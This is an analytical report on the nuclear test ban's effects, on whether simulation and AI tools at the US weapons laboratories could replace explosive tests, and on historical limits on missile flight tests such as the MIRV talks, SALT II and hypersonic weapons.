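New designs went more slowly. In 2004 Congress began funding the Reliable Replacement Warhead, which would have traded some compactness for wider safety margins. The ban influenced the NNSA's choice of the Livermore laboratory's design in 2007, because tests of a related design gave more confidence that engineers could certify it without an explosion. Congress then refused to pay for further development, and the Obama administration cancelled the programme in 2009. Doubts about certification contributed, but the decision was also political. Many members saw no need for a new warhead while the old ones worked and the government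 had not explained its nuclear strategy.

The NNSA's next attempt to field a new warhead without an explosive test is the W93, which it plans to deliver for submarine missiles in the 2030s. The warhead's physics is deliberately conservative because it is based on nuclear designs that the United States tested before 1992. France took a similar approach earlier. It conducted its last six tests in 1995 and 1996, partly to prove a robust design, and then fielded two warheads based on that design, one in 2009 and one in 2016, without testing either in its final form.

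Russia and China publish almost nothing about their warheads. Russia has kept its production lines running and put new missiles into service, probably with warheads that derive from Soviet designs tested before 1990. But Schneider cites a 2017 estimate by Philip Karber of the Potomac Foundation, a research group, that Russia had fitted about half of its 5,000 tactical weapons with new warheads that yield less than a kiloton. The figure of 5,000 is more than twice the American government's usual estimate, which is a reason to treat the rest of the claim with caution. Schneider also quotes Mikhaylov, a laboratory director, on a planned "nuclear scalpel", a small warhead in a hard case that would penetrate 30 to 40 metres of rock, but his description isn't evidence that Russia fielded it.

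China conducted nine tests from 1992 to 1996, which outside analysts usually link to a lighter warhead for mobile missiles. According to the Pentagon, its stockpile grew from the low 200s in 2020 to more than 600 warheads by 2024, and a test ban does not restrict this kind of growth. In a February 2026 article that Schneider quotes, CNN reported that American officials believe China also wants its first low-yield tactical weapons and warheads small enough for one missile to carry several.

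### How much of this was the treaty's doing?

Nuclear testing had almost stopped before the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty existed. There were 47 tests worldwide in 1987, 18 in 1990 and eight in 1992. The Soviet Union tested for the last time in 1990, Britain in 1991 and the United States on 23 September 1992. The Arms Control Association gives much of the credit to protesters in Kazakhstan, who forced the closure of the main Soviet test site in 1991, and to members of Congress, who imposed an American moratorium over President George H. W. Bush's objections.

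The end of the Cold War also removed much of the demand for new warheads, and the United States cancelled several programmes in the early 1990s. The Rocky Flats plant in Colorado, which made the plutonium cores, had stopped work in 1989 over safety and environmental problems, so for years afterwards the country could not have mass-produced a new design even if its laboratories had tested one. After more than a thousand tests, American engineers also had proven warheads for nearly every task the armed forces set them, and another test would have brought only a small improvement.

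These causes explain why the United States and Russia stopped testing better than they explain why no signatory to the treaty has openly resumed. China is the strongest example. It had conducted only 45 tests by 1996, it faced no collapse in demand for warheads, and it is now enlarging its arsenal quickly. It has good military reasons to test new designs at full yield, but it has not done so since July 1996. The United States alleges that China tested secretly in June 2020. Even if that is true, a state that hides its tests and keeps their yields to a few hundred tons severely limits what it can learn.

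The National Academy of Sciences came to a similar view in 2012, in a study that the Arms Control Association quotes. It found that states with testing experience would probably need "several multi-kiloton tests" to deploy new types of strategic weapon outside the range of designs they have already tested. This range is wide for the United States and Russia and narrower for China. So the ban has probably slowed work on designs outside the tested range, especially in countries that had tested least. It has done little to slow changes to designs that already worked. The evidence is partly technical judgment, since nobody can observe the warheads that states would have built without the ban.

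### Where the ban stands in late 2026

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has 188 signatories, and Tonga became the 179th state to ratify it on 7 July 2026, according to *Tonga Ratifies CTBT, Completing Treaty Universalisation in Pacific Region* (2026), an announcement by CTBTO, which runs the treaty's monitoring. The treaty has not entered into force because 44 named states with nuclear facilities must all ratify it first, and nine ratifications are missing. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified, and India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. Russia ratified in 2000 and withdrew its ratification in 2023, but remains a signatory.

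The US Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1999, 51 to 48. Russian officials blame the United States for keeping the treaty out of force, according to Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026). The Deep Cuts Commission's *Preserving the Moratorium on Explosive Nuclear Weapons testing* proposes that China and the United States ratify at about the same time and that Russia ratify again, but no such effort is under way.

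On 30 October 2025, President Trump announced that he had told the Pentagon to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. His energy secretary, Chris Wright, suggested three days later that this meant experiments without a nuclear explosion, but the White House did not confirm it. Russia also threatened to resume testing (Lederer 2026, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*, Associated Press). Russia and China deny Trump's accusation that they have been testing.

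An internal NNSA planning document from February 2026 commits the agency to carrying out the president's testing directive before the end of 2028, according to *Two Nuclear Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Kimball, 2026). The wording Kimball quotes does not specify an explosion, so subcritical experiments might satisfy it. The Arms Control Association, which Kimball directs, estimates that a simple demonstration blast would take at least 18 months to prepare. An instrumented test of several kilotons, from which designers could learn something, might take 36 months or more and cost several hundred million dollars. By these estimates, the deadline leaves enough time for a demonstration but probably too little for an instrumented test.

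In September 2026, Kimball said that the administration had taken no active steps that year to resume explosive tests, though he believed it was still exploring how to do so. In October, Atwood and Winkie (2026) reported in *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* that Washington was pressing Beijing for reciprocal visits to nuclear sites.

### Who loses by abstaining?

Supporters of the ban argue that it preserves an American lead. The United States has conducted 1,032 tests by SIPRI's count, against 715 by Russia and 45 by China, and it can draw on those results whenever it modifies a warhead. Brandon Williams, now the head of the NNSA, told senators at his 2025 confirmation hearing that the United States had collected more test data than anyone else and that he "would not advise" testing. Experts interviewed by Losey (2025, *Experts*) agreed that if the United States resumed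 full tests, other countries would follow and get a chance to catch up. The argument is strongest for China, which has the fewest test results of the three and the most new missiles to arm.

Schneider replies that the lead is shrinking because only the United States is keeping the rules. He says Russia and China have tested secretly since the 1990s and have gained considerably from it over time. He stresses that a test of about 500 tons lets designers study how the boost gas ignites, the step the whole warhead depends on. It would also let China test a small tactical weapon at or near its full yield. American laboratories have done only subcritical experiments since 1992 and have no such check.

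Much of the disagreement depends on the size of the alleged tests. Kimball's association argues that very low-yield tests have no significant military value for an advanced nuclear power. The National Academy's assessment supports this for yields up to a few tons, but it supports Schneider for yields of hundreds of tons, at which partial development of primaries becomes possible. The evidence that anyone has tested at that level is weak. The US government asserts that China prepared for such tests, but the public seismic data on the 2020 event are inconclusive, and Kimball cites a claimed yield of only about ten tons.

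Schneider's remedy is also harder to defend than his diagnosis. He concedes that tests at hundreds of tons are not comparable in value to high-yield tests. If American tests gave China a reason to test openly, it could move from low-yield to high-yield tests and try out compact designs that it now has to assess by calculation. Faster design with AI would give China more designs to try, and so more to gain from testing. The United States would also learn from testing, but it already has many more past results, and it would be giving up a ban that restricts its rivals more. That judgment would change if secret tests at hundreds of tons proved frequent, since a rival could then improve its primaries while American designers relied on data from before 1993.

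## Can simulation and AI replace forbidden nuclear tests?

The United States has not exploded a nuclear weapon since 1992, but the directors of its weapons laboratories still judge every year whether each type of warhead would work. They rely on stockpile stewardship, the use of simulation, laboratory experiments and inspection to keep warheads reliable. If the same methods could show that a new kind of warhead would work, a test ban would no longer hold back new weapons. The laboratories now use AI in this work, which may be bringing them closer to validating new designs without a nuclear test.

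### How stockpile stewardship works

According to the National Academies, the end of testing led the American laboratories to shift from designing new weapons to maintaining the stockpile, which contained eight designs of nuclear explosive in 2002. The National Research Council, the Academies' research arm, describes similar programmes in Russia and France.

Much of the work of maintaining warheads is inspection. The Arms Control Association's *The Future of Nuclear Weapons Without Nuclear Testing*, from 1997, says that technicians withdrew 11 warheads of each type every year, X-rayed them and took them apart. A typical warhead has some 4,000 parts, and engineers can test most of them separately or fly them on a missile with a dummy warhead. Even when nuclear tests were legal, the laboratories did most of this maintenance without them. But under a test ban, engineers can only examine the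 pieces of the nuclear explosive itself, not set it off.

Weapons physicists depend on computer codes to calculate how materials move, heat up and react during a nuclear explosion. They check a code by using it to simulate a warhead that their country tested years ago and comparing the result with the measurements from that test. A mismatch means the code leaves out some of the physics or describes it wrongly.

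New experiments check parts of the calculation. Subcritical experiments show how plutonium behaves under sudden pressure. Fusion laboratories use lasers to squeeze and heat tiny samples until they reach some of the conditions inside a nuclear explosion. The largest American one is the National Ignition Facility at Livermore. The 1997 article judged that much of the facility's planned weapons work had more to do with preserving expertise in case the test ban collapsed than with maintaining existing warheads.

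Ageing creates doubts that these methods can reduce but not remove. Engineers must judge either how decades of radioactive decay have changed an old plutonium core or, if they replace it, whether a modern factory has accurately copied a core that another factory made before the last test. The NNSA is hurrying to make new cores, but *The US government's dangerous rush to produce new plutonium pits* (Spaulding and Asplund, 2026) argues that leading scientists do not think the ageing problem exists. France worried more about copying. Its 2008 defence white paper, which the National Research Council quotes, said that France could not guarantee identical replacements without nuclear tests. France therefore chose the robust design from its last test series.

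### Interpolation and extrapolation

A model that fits past tests is most reliable for cases close to those tests. Suppose an engineer measures a car's braking distance on a dry road. The car needs 10.7 metres to stop from 40 kilometres an hour, 16.7 metres from 50 and 24 metres from 60. These results fit a formula in which the distance grows with the square of the speed, but a straight line also passes within half a metre of all three. If the measurements are no more accurate than that, the engineer cannot tell from them which formula is right.

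Interpolating to 45 kilometres an hour, a speed between those tested, gives 13.5 metres with one formula and 13.8 with the other, so the choice hardly matters. Extrapolating to 130 kilometres an hour, far outside the tested range, gives 113 and 70 metres, and a driver who relies on the wrong formula could crash.

Physics favours the first formula, because a car's kinetic energy grows with the square of its speed. Weapons codes also rest on physics, so they are much better than curves drawn through old results. But brakes may overheat at 130 kilometres an hour, and tests at low speed would not reveal this. The engineer could heat a brake on a workbench, which is roughly what subcritical and fusion experiments do for a weapons code. Only a stop from full speed would show whether the brakes, tyres and road work together as expected.

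A warhead with a refurbished part is usually similar to designs that were tested, while a much lighter warhead of a new design may be very different from them. Designers can interpolate within the tested range that the National Research Council described.

Designers can also compensate for uncertainty with a wider margin, which is the difference between the performance they expect and the minimum they need. A driver with 200 metres of clear road doesn't need to know whether the car will stop in 70 metres or 113. The National Research Council treats a high ratio of margin to uncertainty as a key to confidence, and found that the ratio was relatively high for some American warheads and relatively low for others. Designers can therefore trust a heavy, conservative warhead without a test, even if it is new in some respects. It is much harder to trust a design that gives up margin to save weight.

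### What the scientific reviews concluded

In *Nuclear Testing* (Drell, Cornwall and colleagues, 1995), JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, examined whether American warheads needed further tests. The group had high confidence in the existing warheads, based on more than 1,000 tests, including about 150 of modern types in the previous 20 years. Some past faults had needed a nuclear test to resolve, but the group blamed most of these on incomplete design work, which was partly a result of weaker computers.

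The group recommended subcritical experiments and saw less need for nuclear tests of up to 500 tons. Such tests would add to confidence only if they continued indefinitely, which would turn the ban into a threshold treaty. If a serious fault appeared, repairing it might require tests above about ten kilotons, and the United States could then use the treaty's withdrawal clause. Drell and colleagues also warned engineers against modifications, even well-meant improvements, that could make a warhead less reliable.

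All of this assumed that the United States would continue to develop no new designs. The JASON study is therefore good evidence that existing warheads can be maintained without tests, but not that different ones can replace them without tests. Sandia National Laboratories now calls the W93 the first new American nuclear weapon under development in more than 30 years, so the laboratories are attempting a harder task than the one JASON assessed.

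In 2012 the National Research Council found that the means of maintaining the stockpile without tests were better than the Academies had expected in 2002. It judged that the United States could continue without tests for the foreseeable future if it kept up its staff, factories and experiments. It also found that recent inspections had not supplied the data that later assessments of ageing would need. The council concluded that states other than the established nuclear powers could not have confidence in a modern two-stage weapon without tests of several kilotons. Spring (2012), in *CTBT*, a Heritage Foundation response published a day after the study, argued that the study had not settled the technical dispute because knowledgeable people still disagreed.

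The laboratories' present confidence also concerns existing weapons. Williams, the head of the NNSA, told Congress in writing in 2025 that "the deployed nuclear stockpile remains safe, secure, and effective" without explosive tests, according to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT, the Global Nuclear Test Moratorium*. In the 1990s Siegfried Hecker, then the director of Los Alamos, promised to make stewardship work but conceded that there was "no substitute for full-systems testing". Schneider, who wants tests to resume, goes further and rejects stewardship as a flawed idea, arguing that hardly anything else enters service without a test of the finished product.

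Supporters of the test ban say that simulation is good enough to maintain warheads but not to create new ones. These claims are consistent if only new designs require predictions outside the range of past test data. The Arms Control Association qualifies the second claim, writing that without explosions new designs are "more difficult, although not impossible", to develop, prove and field. How much more difficult depends on how far beyond past tests a simulation code can predict reliably, and AI could change that range.

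### What AI adds

Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory set up its Vidya project in 2019 to bring machine learning into the simulations it uses to assess warheads. Many simulations divide an object into a grid of cells, and when the material swirls, the cells can fold over themselves and ruin the calculation. Designers routinely had to adjust the settings and start again, often several times. The Vidya team trained a neural network to recognise how these folds develop and to loosen the grid just enough to prevent them. The laboratory also plans a "virtual design assistant" that would let one expert do more of the design process alone, and it aims to automate much more of that process by 2030.

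By 2026, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *AI at LLNL*, its researchers had built AI agents that could set up, run and repair programs on supercomputers while people checked the critical decisions. In July, NNSA (2026) announced two new machines for Los Alamos, Mission and Vision, to run simulations and AI agents, and expects full deployment in 2027 and 2028. Williams said they would cut the time for discovery "from months to minutes". These claims, like those for the AI-designed test vehicle Aires Tide, are about speed. Livermore stresses validation, and neither laboratory has announced that AI can certify a new type of warhead without an explosion.

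Running simulations faster doesn't turn extrapolation beyond the test data into interpolation within it. A neural network trained on a simulation code's output reproduces the code's errors along with its physics. Running both braking formulas a million times would still give an AI system no information about how brakes behave when they overheat.

AI could do more by improving the physics. It might find patterns in the old measurements that people missed, locate errors in a simulation code, or choose the laboratory experiment that would remove the most doubt. Any of these would widen the range of designs the laboratories could trust. But the test record is small. Many AI systems learn from millions of examples, while JASON counted about 150 tests of modern American warheads. Vidya's aims include better learning from sparse data, and progress there would matter more to the test ban than a faster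 computer.

AI could also weaken the ban without solving the extrapolation problem. It could search a vast number of designs for ones that offer something militarily new but stay close to past tests or keep a wide margin. This may be the more likely route because it requires many fast calculations, which AI and supercomputers already provide.

Lozano (2025), in *From Ground Zero to Zeroes and Ones*, concedes that simulated data are not as good as real data but wants governments to invest in simulation instead of resuming tests. One of her reasons is that simulation keeps a weapon's true yield secret. This secrecy helps the weapon's owner, but it removes the warning that a test limit depends on.

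### Who has the data

Any AI system that learns from past nuclear explosions will be most useful to the states that conducted the most. The table uses the Arms Control Association's counts, which list two fewer American tests than SIPRI's.

| State | Nuclear tests | Last test |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,030 | 1992 |
| Soviet Union/Russia | 715 | 1990 |
| France | 210 | 1996 |
| Britain | 45 | 1991 |
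| China | 45 | 1996 |
| North Korea | 6 | 2017 |
| India | 3 | 1998 |
| Pakistan | 2 | 1998 |

The count treats explosions set off together as one test, so India has only three although it announced five explosions in 1998 alone.

The United States and Russia can reach many more designs by interpolation than China can, and India and Pakistan can reach very few. But test totals are only a rough guide to useful data, because some explosions served civil projects or basic research. The Arms Control Association's 1997 article also reports that the United States typically used about six tests to develop each new model, while France used about 22. At that rate, France's 210 tests would cover fewer than ten models. Britain has conducted no more tests than China, but it works closely with the American laboratories and can probably draw on some of their experience.

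AI could also help states that have conducted few tests catch up. Much of the relevant physics is now public, and the 1997 article warns against assuming that newcomers must repeat every step the pioneers took. For example, a country can build a modern telephone network without first mastering vacuum tubes. A design assistant that puts experts' skills into software would help most where experts are scarce. Theft is another risk, because anyone who stole an AI model trained on secret test results would get some of the value of those results in a single file.

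### India's objection

India complained about this inequality while states were still negotiating the test ban. On 20 June 1996 its ambassador, Arundhati Ghose, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that India could not sign the draft. India wanted a treaty with no loopholes that would let the nuclear powers keep refining their weapons in laboratories. She pointed out that some of them had kept testing during the talks and had defended the tests partly as a way to gather data for computer simulation.

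On 20 August, according to the Conference on Disarmament's *Final Record of the Seven Hundred and Forty-Sixth Plenary Meeting* (1996), Ghose said she expected subcritical tests, lasers and simulations based on past explosions to produce "fourth-generation nuclear weapons" despite the ban. She argued that giving up underground explosions would mean as little to states with these tools as giving up atmospheric ones had in 1963. She said a truly comprehensive treaty should have "fossilized the technology of nuclear weapons".

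John Holum, head of the US arms control agency, gave the American reply on 1 August, recorded in the Conference on Disarmament's *Final Record of the Seventh Hundred and Forty Third Plenary Meeting* (1996). He said that some critics wanted to ban even mathematical calculations about nuclear explosives, and that nobody could verify such a ban. He also promised that stockpile stewardship would not give the United States the means "to build new types of nuclear weapons" without testing.

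Another American ambassador, Stephen Ledogar, called India "insincere" and said it opposed the treaty to keep its own nuclear option, RFE/RL (1996) reported. Good evidence supports this. India had not asked for limits on laboratory work until 1995. Its foreign minister told parliament in July 1996 that India would keep its option open (*Discussion Under Rule 193*, 1996), and India tested nuclear weapons two years later. But India's motives do not make its argument wrong. Pakistan, which accused India of hypocrisy, also thought the ban should have covered more, though it was ready to accept the draft as a first step.

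Holum was right about verification, and a treaty that banned calculations would probably have failed. His promise about new weapons is less reliable, because it described what American laboratories could do in 1996, not a rule in the treaty. Ghose's forecast has not come true yet, since no state is known to have fielded a fourth-generation weapon. If AI makes simulation good enough to build one, the treaty does not forbid a state from doing so.

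### What would show that AI had weakened the ban?

The clearest sign that simulation and AI are replacing nuclear tests would be a state fielding a warhead far outside the range of designs it has tested, without a new test explosion. For example, India might deploy a hydrogen bomb much more powerful than anything it has tested, or China might put several warheads on one missile, each much lighter than any it tested before 1996. The W93 would not count if it stays as close to old American designs as the NNSA says. Outsiders could easily miss such a deployment, because states keep the weight and yield of most warheads secret.

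Fielding an untested design would show that a government trusted its calculations, but not that they were right. That distinction might matter little to the ban, since other states would have to assume that the weapon worked. Showing that AI was responsible would take more evidence, because governments have accepted untested designs before. There would need to be evidence that the same designers had refused to trust such a design until AI improved their models.

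The laboratories could get better evidence without any explosion. They could train an AI model on some of the old tests, withhold the results of the rest and see how well it predicted them. The withheld tests least like those in the training set would matter most, because predicting them would require extrapolation. The trial would be fair only if the model did not use codes that physicists had already adjusted to fit the withheld results. Governments would probably keep the outcome secret, but a change in the rules for certifying warheads might become known, especially if independent reviewers such as JASON accepted a compact new design based on calculations alone. If laboratory directors instead asked for tests of several kilotons to prove a new design, that would suggest that AI had not yet given them the confidence they needed.

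## Could limits on missile flight tests hold back new delivery systems?

A new warhead can stay close to a design its makers have already exploded, but a new kind of missile needs flight tests, which other countries can track. No treaty has banned all missile flight tests, though the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 banned one class of missile, including its flight tests. Governments have mostly argued over tests of particular new kinds of missile, starting in the late 1960s with missiles that carry several warheads.

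### The failed ban on MIRVs

A multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicle, or MIRV, is one of several warheads that a single missile releases towards separate targets. President Johnson approved the American programme in January 1965, partly so that American missiles could overwhelm a Soviet missile defence. MIRVs also gave an advantage to whichever side attacked first, according to Kieninger (2016), in *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels*, a history drawn from American records. If destroying a missile in its silo takes two warheads, an attacker whose missiles carry one warhead each must use two missiles to destroy one. But when both sides' missiles carry ten, a single missile can destroy five silos and the 50 warheads inside them.

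An American intelligence estimate of July 1968 found that the United States could detect Soviet MIRV flight tests but could not later tell which missiles carried them. Flight testing was therefore the last stage that satellites and radars could monitor. The United States first flight-tested its own MIRVs on 16 August 1968. Within days, Soviet-led troops invaded Czechoslovakia, and the arms talks planned for that autumn did not begin. Raymond Garthoff, an American diplomat who worked on the talks, believes that President Johnson had been ready to propose a complete ban on MIRVs and missile defences.

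By June 1969, engineers had flown seven Minuteman missiles with MIRVs and had scheduled 21 more flights over the next 12 months. Senator Edward Brooke had urged President Nixon in April to propose a mutual moratorium on the tests. One of Brooke's supporters argued in the Congressional Record that halting the final tests was crucial to a "self-enforcing" ban on deployment. Gerard Smith, who was to lead the American delegation, wanted to freeze both sides' missiles and defences. He warned that an agreement that left some weapons unrestricted would only "divert the arms race into the permitted channels". Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, told the president that a moratorium would limit his options. The Joint Chiefs objected that it would require trusting an unpredictable adversary.

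The Senate considered Brooke's resolution just before the talks opened in Vienna in April 1970. According to the Congressional Record (1970), Majority Leader Mike Mansfield described it as a mutual freeze on deploying and testing new strategic weapons, and Brooke said it sought to suspend test flights of re-entry vehicles. Kieninger reports that it passed by 72 votes to 6, though the wording he quotes contains only a request to halt deployment. The two governments then made incompatible proposals.

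| Proposal of April 1970 | Flight tests | Production | Deployment | On-site inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Banned | Allowed | Banned | Required |
| Soviet Union | Allowed | Banned | Banned | None |

Each country's proposal allowed what that country most needed to do. The United States had nearly finished testing MIRVs, so under its proposal it could keep building and storing them. The Soviet Union had not begun testing, and its proposal allowed it to catch up.

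Kieninger thinks the White House designed its offer to satisfy Congress and to fail in Vienna. Nixon's science advisers had told him that American intelligence could monitor a ban without inspectors, and Kissinger knew that Moscow would refuse inspection. *Special SALT Briefing Notes* (1972), from Kissinger's office, gives the official defence that the United States wanted to limit testing and deployment because these were easiest to verify, while the Soviet proposal relied on a production ban that nobody could check without inspectors. That is a fair reason to insist on a test ban, but not to leave production free. A member of the American delegation told WGBH, a Boston broadcaster, that the delegates had asked for permission to add a production ban to their offer and that Washington refused. He also said that senior Soviet officials had told him they believed their government would have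 accepted a test ban, even though it would have left the Soviet Union behind. The delegation never had a chance to find out whether this was true, and Kissinger doubted it.

### Why the ban came too late

In *Preferred Limitations in SALT*, a State Department memorandum written a month before the talks, Spiers (1970) argued that a ban on deployment alone would require inspectors to examine warheads on deployed missiles, which Moscow would almost certainly refuse. He concluded that a MIRV ban had to restrict flight tests. He wanted it to cover every missile with more than one re-entry vehicle, as well as re-entry vehicles that could manoeuvre, and he wanted both sides to announce their permitted flights in advance and keep them to agreed ranges. But he acknowledged that the United States had already tested enough to deploy MIRVs without further flights, so the Soviet Union might reject a ban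 that kept it from catching up.

A ban on flight tests slows a weapon only while its designers still need to learn from flying it. Once one state has finished testing, the ban restricts only its rivals, who then have no reason to sign. The ban also becomes less useful for monitoring, because that state can deploy the weapon without further test flights that radar could detect. The United States completed its MIRV tests in the summer of 1970. After that, according to Kieninger, Moscow could accept only a ban that covered testing, production and deployment together.

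The Soviet Union began its own MIRV tests in the summer of 1973 and started to deploy the missiles in 1974. In 1969 the American arms control agency had already predicted that the large Soviet SS-9 missile could carry eight warheads by 1978, so that 400 of them could aim 3,200 warheads at American silos. In May 1973 Kissinger asked Leonid Brezhnev to halt tests of land-based Soviet MIRVs while the United States kept those it had already deployed. Kissinger privately called the American position "so cynical that I'm embarrassed to put it forward", and Brezhnev refused the request.

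The opportunity lasted less than two years, from the first American flight to the last. A moratorium in June 1969 would have stopped the Minuteman programme after seven of its 28 planned flights. A determined government might still have fielded the missiles after seven flights, since the US Army later activated its first Dark Eagle battery after only two fully successful ones. But American commanders would have had much less reason to trust the new missiles, and Soviet designers would have had no test flights at all.

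### How SALT II used flight tests as a yardstick

The next strategic arms agreement, SALT II, allowed MIRVs and used flight tests to define what it limited. Brezhnev and President Carter signed it in Vienna on 18 June 1979. *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)* recounts that Carter asked the Senate in January 1980 to delay considering it. The treaty never entered into force, although both governments said for some years that they would respect it.

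*Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet* (1979), published by FAS, forbids each side to flight-test or deploy new types of intercontinental missile, except that each may develop one new "light" type, no heavier than the largest light missile already in service. It defines a type as new if nobody had flown it by 1 May 1979. To stop a state from calling a new missile an improved old one, it also defines a missile as new if it has a different number of stages, a different kind of propellant in any stage, or a length, largest diameter, launch-weight or throw-weight that differs by more than five per cent from the old missile's. Throw-weight is the weight of the warheads, the devices that aim and release them, and any decoys.

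The figures below show how the rule would apply to an invented missile.

| Feature | Old missile | Permitted range | Modified missile | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 20 m | 19–21 m | 20.8 m | 4% |
| Largest diameter | 1.8 m | 1.71–1.89 m | 1.85 m | 2.8% |
| Launch-weight | 40 tonnes | 38–42 tonnes | 41.5 tonnes | 3.8% |
| Throw-weight | 1,000 kg | 950–1,050 kg | 1,070 kg | 7% |

The modified missile counts as a new type because its throw-weight is 20 kilograms over the limit. Without those 20 kilograms, it would count as the old type, even if engineers had also fitted a guidance system that made it twice as accurate. They could not get around the limit through a series of small increases, because every version was compared with the 1979 missile. The rule had exceptions for missiles that became lighter because they carried fewer warheads.

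The dimensions of the one permitted new type also could not change by more than five per cent after its 25th launch or its last launch before deployment, whichever came first. Engineers could therefore experiment during development but could not use one permission for a series of different missiles.

The same approach solved the problem that had defeated the MIRV ban, which was that outsiders could not see how many warheads a missile carried. If a state had ever flown a type of missile with MIRVs, every missile of that type counted as MIRVed, and so did every launcher of the type that fired it. Neither side could put more warheads on an existing type of intercontinental missile than that type had carried in tests, which was ten for the largest Soviet type. A missile might practise releasing extra warheads without carrying them, so the negotiators counted each release manoeuvre as a warhead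 even if the missile released nothing. Where silos looked alike, they counted them all towards the MIRV total, including every silo in the Soviet missile fields at Derazhnya and Pervomaysk.

These rules gave states a new reason not to test, since one flight with MIRVs could use up part of a state's quota of launchers. They worked well enough that the 1991 START treaty again used flight tests to count the warheads on new missiles. But they required each side to measure the other's missiles closely, which led to a long dispute about the Soviet SS-25.

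The Soviet Union chose the SS-24, a missile with ten warheads, as its one new type under SALT II. In 1983 it began flight-testing the SS-25, a smaller missile with a single warhead, which it described as a permitted modernisation of the SS-13 from the 1960s. By the end of 1985 the Reagan administration had concluded that the SS-25's throw-weight exceeded the SS-13's by more than five per cent, and that the missile was therefore a forbidden second new type. Moscow replied that the Americans had miscalculated the throw-weight of the SS-13. The treaty did not require either side to declare its throw-weights, so each relied on its own figures.

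START did require such declarations. In 1991 the Soviet Union declared throw-weights of 600 kilograms for the SS-13 and 1,000 for the SS-25. The difference was 400 kilograms, while five per cent of the SS-13's throw-weight is only 30. START defined throw-weight somewhat differently, but that seems unlikely to explain so large a gap. The Americans were probably right, but by then it made no difference, because the Soviet Union had put the SS-25 into service in 1985 and Reagan had cited it in 1986 among his reasons for no longer observing SALT II.

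The rule of one new type also had the perverse effect of giving each state good reason to make its one new missile powerful. The United States used its allowance for the MX, which, like the SS-24, carried ten warheads. Many arms controllers would have preferred small missiles with one warhead each, because they make poor targets for a first strike. The SS-25 was such a missile, and so was the Midgetman that the United States planned in the 1980s. The Midgetman would itself have been a second new type.

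### Quotas and partial bans

In March 1977, two years before SALT II, the Carter administration proposed a simpler limit of six intercontinental missile flight tests a year for each side, as part of a package that included deep cuts in the missiles. Soviet leaders rejected the package within days, mainly because it abandoned the outline Brezhnev had agreed with President Ford in 1974 and cut heavily into their largest missiles. Their rejection is therefore weak evidence about whether they would have accepted the test limit on its own.

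Under a quota of six flights a year, the 28 Minuteman flights with MIRVs would have taken nearly five years instead of about two, even if the United States had tested no other intercontinental missile in that time. The quota would also have covered routine launches to check that old missiles still work. Lower confidence in its missiles would matter more to a state planning a first strike than to one that only wants to retaliate. If an attacker aims two warheads at each of 1,000 silos and each warhead has a 90 per cent chance of success, about ten silos survive. At 70 per cent, about 90 survive, and the attacker can expect far more missiles in return. A retaliating state can lose a third of its warheads to malfunctions and still do enormous damage.

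A partial ban can instead forbid one dangerous way of flying an existing missile. In 1992 the physicists Lisbeth Gronlund and David Wright proposed in the journal *Science & Global Security* that states ban tests of submarine-launched missiles on depressed trajectories, which are lower and flatter than usual. A missile flown this way reaches its target sooner and could hit bomber bases or command posts before anyone had time to react.

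A simplified calculation, which ignores air resistance, the Earth's curvature and engine burn time, shows how much a lower launch angle can shorten a warhead's flight. A warhead launched at 45 degrees to a target 2,000 kilometres away climbs to 500 kilometres and lands after about 10.6 minutes. Launched at 15 degrees, it climbs to only 134 kilometres and lands after 5.5 minutes. It must start about 40 per cent faster to cover the same distance, but a missile built for much longer ranges can reach that speed.

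A ban on testing submarine missiles on low flight paths would have required little of either side, because neither was known to have run such tests and neither would have had to give up a missile. Radars can also measure how high a missile climbs, which would have helped each side check compliance. But the missiles already existed, so a commander could still have fired one on a low path in war without having practised it. It would have been less accurate, though an attack on an airfield needs less accuracy than an attack on a silo. Governments never adopted the ban.

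### The hypersonic debate of 2015

In 2015 the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* published a debate on whether to ban flight tests of hypersonic missiles. China and the United States were testing them at the time, but no country had put one into service. Gubrud (2015), in *Just say no*, argued for a ban that would cover two kinds of weapon. A boost-glide vehicle rides a rocket into space, re-enters the atmosphere and then glides for up to thousands of miles, starting at 10 to 20 times the speed of sound. A hypersonic cruise missile flies at 5 to 10 times the speed of sound, powered by a scramjet, an engine that burns fuel in air moving through it faster than sound.

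Gubrud based his argument on the test record. American long-range gliders had failed in 2010 and 2011, and another American type succeeded in 2011 but blew up in 2014. China had flown its glider four times since January 2014, with at least one spectacular failure. These results showed that such weapons were possible but that nobody could make them reliable without more flights. Gubrud argued that no government would plan a surprise attack around a weapon it had not thoroughly tested, and that full tests had to take place in the open air, where sensors in space, at sea and on land could observe them. One country could begin by announcing a moratorium and inviting others to join, and a treaty could follow.

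Gubrud thought a ban would carry little risk, because hypersonic missiles were not enough for a disarming first strike, and because no state could perfect them in secret and then mass-produce them before its rivals noticed and caught up.

Two other contributors, Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment and the Indian aerospace engineer Rajaram Nagappa, agreed that the weapons were dangerous but thought a ban impractical. Part of the disagreement was about civilian aircraft, because scramjets might one day power space planes that cross oceans in an hour. Gubrud doubted that these would ever be profitable, but he was willing to exempt them because they would be much larger than missiles. Zhao (2015), in *Banning Hypersonics*, argued that this exemption would be a loophole big enough to ruin the ban. A space plane could carry bombs, its developers would probably begin with small prototypes that resembled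 cruise missiles, and a state might scale a successful space plane down into a weapon. This is a serious objection to a ban on cruise missile tests, but a much weaker one to a ban on rocket-launched gliders, which do not need a scramjet.

The second difficulty was defining a hypersonic missile. Nagappa had pointed out that the warheads of ordinary ballistic missiles also travel at hypersonic speeds. Gubrud (2015) replied that these warheads do so mostly above the atmosphere, while a hypersonic missile has to endure a long flight through the air. He suggested that negotiators define the banned weapons by size, speed, type of propulsion and the distance they cover in hypersonic flight.

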